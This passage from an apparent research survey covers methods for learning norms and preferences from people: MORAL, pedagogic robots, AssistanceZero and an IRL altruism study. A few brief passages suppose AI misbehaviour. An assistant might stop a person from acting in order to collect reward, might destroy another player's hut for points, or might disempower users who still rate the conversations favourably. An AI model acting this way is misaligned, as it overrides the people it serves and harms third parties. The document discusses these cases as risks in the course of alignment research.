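In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), Noothigattu and colleagues taught an agent to play the video game Pac-Man under the norm of not eating ghosts. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes the two policies they trained. For the first, they used IRL to infer a reward from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, then used reinforcement learning to turn this reward into a policy that respects the norm. The second learned only to score points. An algorithm called the "orchestrator" switched between them during play. The resulting Pac-Man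 played well without eating ghosts.

The game meets the formal definition of an ethical task because a norm restricts how the agent can pursue its goal. But the game has little ethical content, and a ban on turning left would have tested the same methods.

With switching, an observer can see which policy is in control at any moment, but the combined behaviour can only be a sequence of moves from two separately trained policies. If one policy would take our robot through the bus stop and the other would take it round, alternating between them could leave the robot moving back and forth at the kerb. The designer also has to set the balance between the policies by hand. The idea is still current, and *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes an orchestrator that would select or blend policies based on virtues, overall welfare and explicit rules.

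### How MORAL combines demonstrators

The main application of AIRL to ethical tasks is Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning, or MORAL (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022). MORAL combines the rewards of several demonstrators instead of switching between policies, and uses preference comparisons to balance those rewards.

The first stage runs AIRL separately on each demonstrator's recordings. If one demonstrator helps strangers and another picks up litter, the result is one reward for helping and another for tidiness. Each run also produces a policy that imitates its demonstrator.

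The learned rewards may have very different scales. If the helper's reward adds up to 200 over a typical trip and the tidier's to 10, the first would far outweigh the second. MORAL therefore divides each reward by the absolute value of the total that its own imitation policy earns, so that both totals have a magnitude of 1. This puts the rewards on a common scale but does not show that the two demonstrators care equally strongly.

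The second stage learns a weight for each reward. The agent's overall reward for a trip τ is

r(τ) = w₁r₁(τ) + w₂r₂(τ) + …

where no weight can be negative. The designer can include a hand-written reward for the task as one of the terms. MORAL begins with a wide range of possible weights and repeats three steps:

1. *Train* the agent on the reward given by the average of the weights still considered plausible.
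2. *Ask* a judge which of two of the agent's recent trips is better.
3. *Update* the probabilities of the weights with Bayes' rule, using the usual formula for preference comparisons.

Suppose trip A scores 3 for helping and 1 for tidiness, while trip B scores 1 and 3. If the weights are 0.8 for helping and 0.2 for tidiness, A is worth 2.6 and B 1.4, so the judge should choose A with probability 0.77. If the weights are swapped, the probability is 0.23. When the judge chooses A, the odds of the first set of weights over the second are multiplied by about 3.3.

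Some questions would not help distinguish the two sets of weights. If A scored 3 on both counts and B scored 1 on both, either set would predict a preference for A with probability 0.88. MORAL searches for pairs of trips where either answer would rule out many possible weights. Comparing every possible pair would take too long, so the search is limited to trips the agent has recently made. Its questions therefore can't cover behaviour the agent has never tried.

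Peschl and colleagues also proved that when all the rewards come from maximum-entropy IRL and the weights add up to 1, the best policy is the one that departs least, on a weighted average, from the behaviour of the individual demonstrators. They measure departure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises doing things that a demonstrator would almost never do.

### Saving people or fighting a fire

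The first test, Emergency, takes place on a six-by-six grid. Six people are lost in a burning building, and the agent has 75 steps. Its assigned goal is to fight the fire, and it earns 0.1 for every step it spends at an extinguisher in the corner. This reward doesn't account for the people, so an agent that followed only the reward would go to the corner and stay there. This is a clear ethical task because each rescue takes time away from fighting the fire.

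Programs played all the human roles in the experiment. The demonstrator was an agent trained to save as many people as possible, and AIRL learned a reward from 50 of its demonstrations. The judge followed a fixed rule, preferring the trip that saved more people or, in a tie, the trip with more time at the extinguisher.

After 25 comparisons, MORAL's agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40.08 steps on the fire. After ten, it already saved everyone consistently but spent less time on the fire.

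Peschl and colleagues compared this with the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, which learns its entire reward from comparisons. Given 1,000 comparisons from the same simulated judge, an agent trained with the 2017 method saved 5.62 people but spent only 12.32 steps on the fire. The reported margins for people saved overlap, so the two methods differ clearly only in the fire task. Peschl and colleagues suggest that the single reward model could forget what it had learned about the fire as it learned more about saving people.

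The result supports combining several kinds of information, but it doesn't show that MORAL learns 40 times as much from each comparison. MORAL also had the 50 demonstrations and the exact reward for the fire task, whereas the other method had to learn both goals from the judge's answers. Peschl and colleagues gave the other method the extra comparisons to make up for this.

### Deliveries, strangers and vases

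The second test, Delivery, has demonstrators who disagree, whereas Emergency had only one demonstrator and a judge with simple priorities. An agent moves around a 16-by-16 grid with 12 places to deliver parcels, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles it could clean, and eight vases that break if it steps on them. It has 50 steps, which is too few to make every delivery, help everyone and clean every tile.

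The hand-written reward gave 1 point per delivery and depended on nothing else. The two demonstrators were again trained programs. One helped people and the other cleaned tiles, and both tried to avoid the vases.

The vases stand for a norm that people follow without being asked. Peschl (2021) developed MORAL in the master's thesis *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, which argues that people may be unable to demonstrate some values explicitly but generally follow norms in their daily behaviour. A person fetching a parcel walks round a vase without thinking, and a recording of the errand captures this even if nobody would have listed "don't break vases" among the instructions.

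For each run, Peschl and colleagues gave the simulated judge a target mix of deliveries, help and cleaning, such as 3:1:1. The judge preferred whichever trip came closer to that mix. With 25 comparisons per run, MORAL found policies for a wide variety of mixes, and most of the policies matched their targets closely.

The more weight the agent put on the delivery reward, the more vases it broke, because that reward gave it no reason to avoid them. Some weightings still produced agents that delivered a reasonable number of parcels and left the vases intact.

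The judge's rule is an odd model of a person because it depends only on proportions. Under this rule, a trip with three deliveries, one person helped and one tile cleaned is as good as one with nine, three and three. A human judge would presumably care that the second trip helped two more people. In practice the learned rewards made the agent do more of everything, so this defect did not show.

Peschl and colleagues also ran the comparison-only method on three of the mixes. It roughly matched the targets, but its policies were not *Pareto-optimal*, meaning it was still possible to improve on one objective without doing worse on another. For the two mixes that favoured helping or cleaning, it also failed to learn to avoid the vases. The comparison was awkward to set up because the judge's rule for MORAL never mentions vases, so the researchers had the judge prefer trips whose results were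 closer to those MORAL had achieved. The comparison-only method was therefore learning to reproduce MORAL's results and could at best match them.

### A judge who prefers broken vases

To test whether a judge with bad intentions could turn the agent against the norm, Peschl and colleagues gave MORAL 25 comparisons from a simulated judge who always preferred the trip that broke more vases. The number of broken vases, averaged over three training runs, still fell during training.

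This is because the judge can change only the weights. Suppose breaking a vase loses 2 points under the helper's reward and 1 point under the cleaner's. No weight can be negative, so every mixture of the two rewards still penalises breaking vases. At worst, the judge shifts all the weight to the cleaner's reward, which lowers the penalty to 1 point.

The protection disappears if even one demonstrator disagrees. If the cleaner doesn't care about vases, the judge can move all the weight to the cleaner, and the agent will ignore the vases. If the cleaner values each broken vase at 1 point, weights of 0.2 for the helper and 0.8 for the cleaner make every broken vase worth −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4 points, so the agent will look for vases to break. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only when each of the combined rewards leads to safe behaviour.

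This test also left out the delivery reward, which is the same whether or not vases break. A working delivery robot would need some reward for delivering, and the main Delivery experiment had already shown that giving this reward more weight led to more breakages, even though the judge in that experiment wasn't trying to cause damage.

The same restriction limits well-meaning judges. If all the demonstrators push past people at the bus stop, every mixture of their rewards may favour pushing, and in that case no series of comparisons can remove the habit. The safeguard preserves whatever behaviour the demonstrators share, whether good or bad.

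### Unreliable answers and reused rewards

A real judge will sometimes give the wrong answer. Peschl and colleagues simulated this in Delivery by replacing some of the judge's 50 answers with random ones. Replacing 10% made the agent's behaviour noticeably less faithful to the target mix, and replacing more did less additional damage. Even with 30% random answers, carefully chosen questions gave slightly better results than random questions with perfect answers.

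This is encouraging, although the test was milder than it sounds. A random choice between two trips is right half the time, so 30% random answers means about 15% are wrong. These errors also have no pattern, so the test doesn't cover systematic mistakes. If a judge never notices when the robot cuts in front of wheelchair users, more questions would only make MORAL more confident in the wrong weights. Peschl and colleagues call random noise "only an approximation of human error" and expect human feedback to be less consistent than their simulations.

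Performance also fell when they trained new agents on rewards that AIRL had already learned. They concluded that each reward was entangled with the situations its original agent had encountered during training. A reward fitted to one agent's trips can be badly wrong about places that agent rarely went.

This matters for MORAL because its second stage always reuses the rewards. An agent that combines helping and cleaning will reach situations that neither imitation policy visited often. The rewards in MORAL's formulas also depend on both states and actions, so the AIRL theorem about state-only rewards does not cover them. The good results in Emergency and Delivery show that the problem was tolerable on small grids where every trip used the same kinds of objects, but neither environment tests a move from a grid to a street. Peschl and colleagues expect that better IRL methods could replace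 AIRL without changing the rest of MORAL.

MORAL is also difficult to scale to many demonstrators, because it learns a separate reward for each one and needs every recording labelled by demonstrator. Peschl and colleagues suggest grouping similar behaviour automatically when there are too many demonstrators to handle individually.

### Learning how agents weigh named values

MORAL learns each demonstrator's norms from behaviour, then uses comparisons to weight them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do the reverse. They start with a list of named values, use comparisons to learn what each value means in practice, and then use IRL to find how much weight a particular agent gives each one. They use Deep Maximum Entropy IRL rather than AIRL. It descends from the method that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi drivers.

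The comparisons have to be graded, which means the judge has to report the size of each difference as well as its direction. If one firefighting plan is better for saving lives and another is more professional, the choice of an agent that weights the two values equally depends on how much better each plan is on its stronger value.

The first test simulates a fire in a tall building, with 1,200 possible states. It involves two values that can conflict in a way people would recognise as ethical. Professionalism means following good firefighting practice, and proximity means saving as many lives as possible, even in dangerous conditions. Evacuating people from a fierce fire without knowing the state of the building scores well on proximity but may be poor practice, because it endangers the firefighter.

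For each value, the algorithm learned from 10,000 graded comparisons. The learned rewards predicted with over 98% accuracy which of two plans an agent would prefer. IRL also recovered the weights of all six simulated firefighters almost exactly. For example, it estimated 0.201 and 0.800 for an agent whose true weights were 0.2 and 0.8.

The second test uses part of the Shanghai road network. Simulated drivers choose routes according to how they weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency, which stand for low fuel use, lower speeds and short travel times. Here the learned policies reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly, apart from ties, but some of the weights were wrong:

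| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Accuracy on random pairs of routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row does not care about sustainability, yet the algorithm gives sustainability a weight of about 15%. This happens because fast roads in this network also tend to use less fuel, so a driver who wants to save time and one who wants to save fuel often take the same route. This reward ambiguity would matter if someone used the weights to infer what the driver values, or applied them in a city where the quickest roads burn the most fuel.

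Even correct weights are easy to misread. In an example from the study, one route takes 1.8 units of time and uses 2.0 of fuel, while another takes 2.1 of time and uses 1.2 of fuel. A driver who gives time twice the weight of fuel scores the first at −5.6 and the second at −5.4, and so takes the slower route. The weights are meaningful only together with the units, so saying that this driver "cares twice as much about time" can be misleading.

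Several features of the experiments made the problem easier than it would be with people. The IRL step used the agents' exact policies, where a real application would have only a limited number of recorded trips. The agents chose by their values alone, except to break ties. They also all agreed on what each value meant. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say this assumption may fail in a multicultural society. They have tested a related method on real data, but only for single decisions, not sequences of actions.

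### The limits of simulated humans

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues could tell that the Shanghai weights were wrong only because they had chosen the true weights themselves. With real drivers, they would have seen perfect predictions and could easily have reported that a driver with no interest in sustainability cared about it. Simulations are therefore particularly good at exposing errors in the learned weights when the predicted behaviour is correct. They also let researchers test what a malicious judge can achieve.

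If a method cannot recover the values of a simulated agent that never gets tired or changes its mind, it is unlikely to do better with a person in the same situation.

Success is harder to interpret, and it is stronger evidence the further the simulated human departs from what the algorithm assumes. The simulated firefighters chose their actions with the same kind of noisy-rationality calculation that the IRL algorithm used to interpret them, so its near-perfect recovery of their weights is roughly what one would expect. MORAL's tests were somewhat harder, because the algorithm assumed a judge who adds up weighted rewards and sometimes errs, while the judge in Emergency followed a strict order of priorities and the one in Delivery compared proportions. MORAL worked with both, which is modest evidence that it does not need a judge who fits its formula exactly. However, both judges had definite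 preferences that were not influenced by what they had just seen.

A more basic limitation is that the norms in these experiments were simple enough to program. To produce the demonstrations in Emergency, the researchers trained an agent to maximise the number of people saved, so they had already written the norm down as a reward. The experiment shows that AIRL can recover such a norm. But a simulated human can't demonstrate a norm that nobody knows how to program, such as when it is rude to squeeze past someone on a pavement.

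Only data from people can test such norms. An altruism study with 300 participants shows that collecting this data is feasible. With human data, however, researchers can check a learned reward only against choices they held back from training.

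## Experiments with people as collaborators

CIRL predicts that people will change their behaviour to teach a machine that shares their goal, and that a machine that expects this will learn more from them. Experiments show that people do adapt their demonstrations when they mean to teach. It is much less clear that a machine should rely on them doing so, and the most successful assistant tested with people so far did not depend on deliberate teaching.

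### How people demonstrate when they mean to teach

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people who were just doing a task with people who were showing someone else how to do it. Their model of a teacher builds on ordinary IRL. An observer who sees a route j works out how probable each reward function R is, using the noisy-rationality formula. The teacher anticipates this and chooses routes according to

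P(show j | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | j)^α

where α sets how reliably the teacher picks the most informative route. The same idea explains why 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2, although random sampling is equally likely to produce either set.

In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved around a small grid with three possible goals. The researchers told everyone where the reward was. They paid the first group for reaching it and the second group according to how well a partner would do after watching their moves. Reaching the goal already reveals where it is, but the second group still tended to choose routes that ruled out the other goals early. They did so on an average of 1.82 of the three trials for each of two goals, compared with 1.05 for the first group. The second group also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model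 had not predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been trying to signal a direct diagonal path.

The second experiment, with another 60 people, was closer to learning a reward function. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or cost two points to step on. Reaching the goal was worth ten points. People in the showing group knew that someone else would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their own bonus. They visited more of the safe colours than the other group did, and walked on coloured tiles even when they could have used white ones, which were always safe. They also went back to tiles they had already visited, on average 1.38 times, against 0.10 in the other group.

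Ho and colleagues gave both sets of routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which learned the true rewards more accurately from the people who were showing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found the same with simulated demonstrators, but in this experiment real people produced the informative routes without being told how the algorithm learned.

The experiment did not require people to give up reward in order to teach, though that sacrifice is what makes teaching interesting in CIRL. Stepping on safe tiles carried no penalty, and the two groups earned about the same number of points. Participants also believed they were teaching a person, and might behave differently with a robot. Neither task tested ethical behaviour, because people lost points for a wrong step but hurt nobody.

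### Should a machine expect to be taught?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot interprets a person's actions as teaching but the person isn't teaching. A *literal* person simply pursues their goal, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions to inform the robot. The paper also calls robots literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person they assume they are learning from.

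In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts undecided and sees someone use the pavement, a literal robot raises its probability that the grass is forbidden to two thirds. A pedagogic robot becomes certain, because it assumes the person would have crossed the grass if allowed. If the person was only walking to work, this certainty is unjustified, and the robot no longer has a reason to ask. The opposite mistake is milder, since a literal robot watching a pedagogic person only learns less than it could.

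Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in any game where the two players share a payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the pairs are:

1. Pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. Pedagogic person, literal robot
3. Literal person, literal robot
4. Literal person, pedagogic robot

The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a literal robot. The next step of the proof assumes that a person's teaching does no worse with a literal robot than ordinary behaviour would, though it need not be optimal. A pedagogic person with a literal robot therefore does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so a literal person does no better with a pedagogic robot.

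Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the routes from the coloured-tile experiment. Each robot guessed which of the eight possible reward functions was the true one. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly. The pedagogic robot had done better with simulated teachers, so the problem was that real teachers did not behave like the model.

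Part of the explanation is that people vary. Only 70% of those asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal robot at 90%, so real people must also depart from the model in ways the mixture doesn't capture.

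A better model of people does not necessarily solve the problem. A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's moves much more accurately, but a robot using it was no better at guessing the reward. A numerical example from Milli and Dragan, adapted here to the delivery robot, shows how a model that predicts behaviour better can lead to worse guesses. Suppose the robot has recordings of three trips by indifferent operators and six by considerate ones. One of the indifferent trips and two of the considerate trips used a back street that avoids the bus stop. In an accurate model, both kinds of operator take the back street a third of the time, so a robot that starts undecided stays undecided when it sees such a trip. A less accurate model, in which considerate operators take it two thirds of the time, leads the robot to favour the considerate type, which is correct for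 two of the three trips. The less accurate model gives better guesses here because its error offsets the robot's mistaken assumption that the two kinds of operator made equally many trips.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's argument that a pedagogic robot is easier to steer is partly a reply to Milli and Dragan's work, but the two measure different things. Milli and Dragan scored a guess made after a finished demonstration, whereas a person working alongside a robot can see it going wrong and respond. However, the evidence from real people favours the literal robot, and the argument for the pedagogic one has been tested only by calculation so far. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier for people to teach, which may mean simpler robots.

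### Building houses with AssistanceZero

The experiments described so far used recorded demonstrations and at most eight reward functions. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) put people and an assistant together in a much larger game, based on the building game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Both move around a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, placing and breaking blocks of various types. They share a score, which rises by one point for each correct change and falls by one for each incorrect change. There are about 10^400 possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier assistance games.

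PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after several modifications, the best version built only 7% of the house. One modification rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might benefit from stopping the person from acting so that it could do the work.

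Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network with a memory of the game so far produces four things: suggested actions for the assistant, an estimate of the future score, the probability of each block type at every position in the finished house, and a prediction of the person's next action. The assistant uses them in a *tree search*, which explores possible futures by repeating these steps:

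1. *Pick an assistant action* that has looked good so far or that the search has seldom tried.
2. *Sample a reply* from the predicted actions of the person.
3. *Estimate the reward* by averaging over the houses the person might want.
4. *Continue* until the search reaches a new situation, then use the network's estimate of the future score and update the values of the actions that led there.

The average in the third step is

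expected reward = Σ P(θ | history) · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where θ is now a complete plan of a house. If the assistant assigns a 70% probability to wood at some position, placing wood there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, ignoring its effect on later moves. At 40% it is worth −0.2, so the assistant should wait or work on something it is more sure about, such as digging out a foundation. During training the network learns to suggest the actions that the search preferred, and to predict the real house and the person's real moves.

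With one simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's placing and breaking actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers turned off its search after training, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during play.

### A model of the builder

Training needs a huge number of games, so a program has to stand in for the person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several such programs with human builders. In the table, prediction error measures how little probability a program gave to the actions people took, so lower is better.

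| Model of the person | Prediction error | House built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with tree search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The two models that only maximised reward built too efficiently and predicted people poorly. Assistants trained with them did worst when paired with other simulated builders. These failures are a problem for the many CIRL results that rely on noisy rationality, at least in complicated tasks. Pure imitation predicted individual actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it finished much less of the house than people did. The combined model largely avoided both problems, and the researchers used it to train their final assistant. The imitation data came from only 18 games played by five people, and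 an experienced player acted as the assistant in half of the games.

For comparison, the researchers built two other assistants. One worked like autocomplete, predicting what a builder would do next without seeing the plan and acting when it was confident. The other started from the first and learned to imitate the experienced human assistant, much as developers fine-tune a language model on good answers. When the combined model played the builder, these two assistants reduced its actions from 245 to 240 and 241, while AssistanceZero reduced them to 179. The researchers did not train a full RLHF assistant, so the comparison doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF. They left it out partly because people would find it hard to judge a single step such as moving left.

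### Sixteen builders

In a study, sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human who could not see the plan. Participants did not know which assistant they had.

On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer placing and breaking actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

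The sample is small, but the difference in ratings between the two trained assistants is large compared with the uncertainty in each (about 0.3 to 0.4 points). People and the assistant also worked together without agreeing on a code, which bears on the coordination problem. The experiment provides less evidence about whether people teach, because the assistant adapted to a fixed model of the builder during training, and a participant who breaks a misplaced block may simply want it gone. *AssistanceZero* shows that a machine can treat helping as a game with a hidden shared goal and be useful to real people, even if they don't play the sophisticated role they have in CIRL.

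The task had no ethical content. The only interests in the game were the builder's, and the assistant's goal was to serve them.

### A robot arm and a clothes hanger

Physical robots have to learn from far fewer trials. In *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation*, van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger (2024) tested an IRL method with 24 people aged 19 to 77, most of them novices. Each person and a robot arm held a clothes hanger together and moved it between three supports. The robot had information about where the supports were but not about which one the person was heading for. People also chose how they preferred to get there, such as moving the hanger sideways before lowering and rotating it.

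After each trip, the robot used maximum-entropy IRL to update its estimate of the person's preferences. During the next trip, it used Bayes' rule to infer the destination from the person's movements. Unlike in CIRL, the robot also had its own reward. It lost 1 point for an action that the person resisted or that had no effect, and 0.33 for staying passive when it could have helped. If we ignore later moves, it should act when its chance of being wrong is below about a third. The designers chose these penalties, which determined how readily the robot acted. The person could always overpower the arm, which went limp when it met resistance.

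Each participant made nine trips with the learning robot and nine with an imitator that repeated what the person had last done in the same situation. The learning robot chose at least as many correct actions as the imitator on most trips, and often considerably more. The imitator did better only on the third trip, the only one on which people headed for the same place as on their last trip from that support. Participants found the task easier with the learning robot (p = 0.006) and felt that it supported their intentions better (p = 0.007). They also trusted it more, but did not report significantly less effort. They generally exerted more force when the robot was more active, whether or not its actions were correct. Several people found its straight-line movements slow or unnatural.

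These results are encouraging but modest. Van der Spaa and colleagues made twelve comparisons of the questionnaire answers, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The better choice of actions is firmer evidence that IRL can learn a novice's preferences within a few minutes. Again, the task did not involve ethics, because the preferences concerned only how to carry a hanger.

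Before learning from a trip, the robot deletes any loops, on the assumption that they come from its own mistakes or the person's attempts to correct them. This is sensible when the robot is inexperienced, but it fits badly with the experiments on teaching. The people in the coloured-tile experiment went in loops on purpose to show which tiles were safe, and a robot that deleted those loops would lose that information.

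### Language models as players

Researchers can also treat a conversation with a language model as an assistance game. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, designed REVOIR, a system for such games that needs no extra training. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates how the user might answer a question and how much the answer would improve its final response. Like the delivery robot deciding whether to consult its operator, REVOIR asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking and answering. When users can correct a response afterwards, REVOIR also counts the information gained by acting.

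In one test, an assistant planned household tasks like making breakfast for simulated users whose preferences, such as non-dairy milk, were hidden. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences, and about 50% without them. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR did with examples. In a separate question-answering test, ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when given more time to reason, apparently because they used the time to improve their answer to one reading of the question.

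Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used human annotators to check their simulated user in the question-answering test. The annotators agreed with it on 72 of 89 decisions about whether to accept an answer. No real users took part in the main tests, and the researchers leave testing with real users to future work.

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose training language models in assistance games. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model, given the real task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would therefore gain little by merely appearing helpful. As in Minecraft, though, this would depend on a realistic model of the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found the simulations to be unreliable substitutes.

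Better user simulators seem to produce better assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), 283 people worked with pairs of assistants on writing tasks such as blog posts. They preferred an assistant trained with a simulator that had been fine-tuned to act as a user over both the original assistant and one trained with a different simulator. The assistant trained with the other simulator did about as well as the original. This supports one part of the proposal, but the study did not test an assistant that tracks its uncertainty about a hidden goal.

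*Empowerment* is a related approach that aims to leave people with more control over what happens next. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) used it to train a coding assistant that completes the obvious parts of a program and leaves the decisions to the programmer. In a double-blind study of 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a standard one, accepted its suggestions more often and deleted less of what they had accepted. None of these language-model studies used an ethical task, since the aim was always to give users what they wanted.

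### From building tasks to ethical ones

Success at building and carrying matters for ethical tasks because a considerate delivery robot also has to notice what its operator is trying to do, generalise from a few examples and change course when corrected. AssistanceZero and the robot arm did all of this with real people, which is better evidence than a simulation could give. If machines had failed to infer the plan of a house, we would have little reason to expect them to infer someone's views about strangers.

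However, an assistant can be excellent at this and still have no regard for anyone else. Suppose another player's hut stands where the builder wants a garden. Under the rules of the Minecraft game, every block of the hut is an error, so the assistant earns a point for each one it breaks. An assistant that understands the builder better would destroy the hut faster. The study would become an ethical task if it included such a hut and the researchers also measured what happened to its owner. The assistant would learn to spare the hut only by working with a builder who cared about the owner.

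Corrections are also easier to give in building tasks, where a participant can compare a wall with the plan and see at once that it is one block too high. But an operator may never see the person their robot has pushed aside. An operator who does see it may be unsure how much inconvenience to a stranger is acceptable, and so has no equivalent of the plan to teach from. The results on teaching also suggest that if an operator fails to slow down for a queue because they are distracted, a robot that expects to be taught may learn that the queue doesn't matter.

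The usual measures of success have a similar limitation. Fewer actions and higher ratings show that an assistant helps the person using it, though ratings can mislead even about that. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that it might be disempowering people in ways they would regret. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. In an ethical task, the people whose welfare is at stake may not be users, so a study would have to measure the effects on them directly.

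## Experiments that learn moral behaviour from people

The people who built houses and moved clothes hangers with a machine had only their own interests to consider. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people a chance to help a stranger by accepting a lower score themselves, and used IRL to learn rewards from their behaviour. The demonstrators were 300 adults living in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, rather than programs as in MORAL.

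### Sharing onions

Each participant played three one-minute rounds of a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs work in separate kitchens, and each earns 10 points for every onion soup they deliver. A soup needs three onions. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef can leave an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but doing so leaves less time to make soup.

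Participants had the easier kitchen in rounds 1 and 3. They did not know that the other chef was a program, which called for help whenever it walked past the bridge empty-handed. In round 2 the two chefs swapped kitchens, and the program left onions on the bridge for a randomly chosen half of the participants but never for the rest.

This is an ethical task because helping the other chef conflicts with the goal of scoring points. The conflict was mild, since the researchers paid everyone the same regardless of score. The conflict also depended on participants believing there was somebody to help, and the researchers did not ask whether they believed this.

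In round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The groups did not differ significantly in the later rounds. Participants who received help in round 2 shared about twice as much in round 3 as in round 1, while those who received none hardly changed how much they shared.

The participants' recorded play served as demonstrations, but they were not trying to teach the machine, as a person in CIRL would, or to make it fail. In the University of Washington's account of the study, co-author Andrew Meltzoff compares this way of learning with how children pick up values, which he calls "more 'caught' than 'taught'". For IRL, the researchers used only round 1, before the program had helped or refused to help anyone.

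### From onions to a reward

The algorithm was maximum entropy deep IRL, the method that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used on simulated firefighters. Unlike AIRL, it has no classifier. Oliveira and colleagues cut the recordings into short trips, each beginning when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Of the 2,958 trips, 476 ended at the bridge.

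A neural network turned 18 numbers describing each moment of the game into a reward. The numbers covered things like the chef's position relative to the stove and whether the other chef had an onion. The algorithm started with an arbitrary reward and repeated three steps:

1. *Train* an agent to maximise the current reward.
2. *Count* how often the agent would be in each state.
3. *Adjust* the reward of each state s in proportion to (people's visits to s) − (agent's visits to s).

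If people left onions on the bridge more often than the agent did, for example, the reward for having an onion there went up.

The researchers learned one reward from each group. For comparison, they also learned a "fully altruistic" reward from trips that ended at the bridge and a "non-altruistic" one from trips that ended at the pot. The two groups' rewards differed mainly in how much they valued helping:

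| Feature of the game | Reward learned from White participants | Reward learned from Latino participants |
|---|---|---|
| Onions in the chef's own pot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion on the bridge | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Other chef has an onion | 0.08 | 0.27 |

To compare whole rewards, the researchers divided the average reward per step of a sharing trip by that of a cooking trip. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives these "sharing ratios" as 0.43 for the non-altruistic agent, 0.45 and 0.65 for the White and Latino groups' agents, and 0.78 for the fully altruistic agent. The two versions agree on the main results for the participants.

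The agents are in the right order, but the gaps between them are odd. White participants shared onions, yet the reward learned from them is almost the same as one learned from trips on which nobody shared. Latino participants shared 1.7 times as much as White participants, but their values for helping in the table are more than three times as high. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a small change in a reward can change a close decision and a large one can make no difference. But it means the learned values don't measure how altruistic the participants were.

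The researchers then applied the same rewards to six rearranged kitchens without relearning them. The Latino group's agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six. In a kitchen where sharing took more steps than cooking, which one would expect to discourage sharing, its ratio rose to 0.81, higher than the fully altruistic agent's ratio in the original kitchen. The ratio uses the average reward per step, so it doesn't directly count the extra walking against sharing. A better test would have people play in the new kitchens too, and compare how many onions they and the agents gave away.

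### The donation decision

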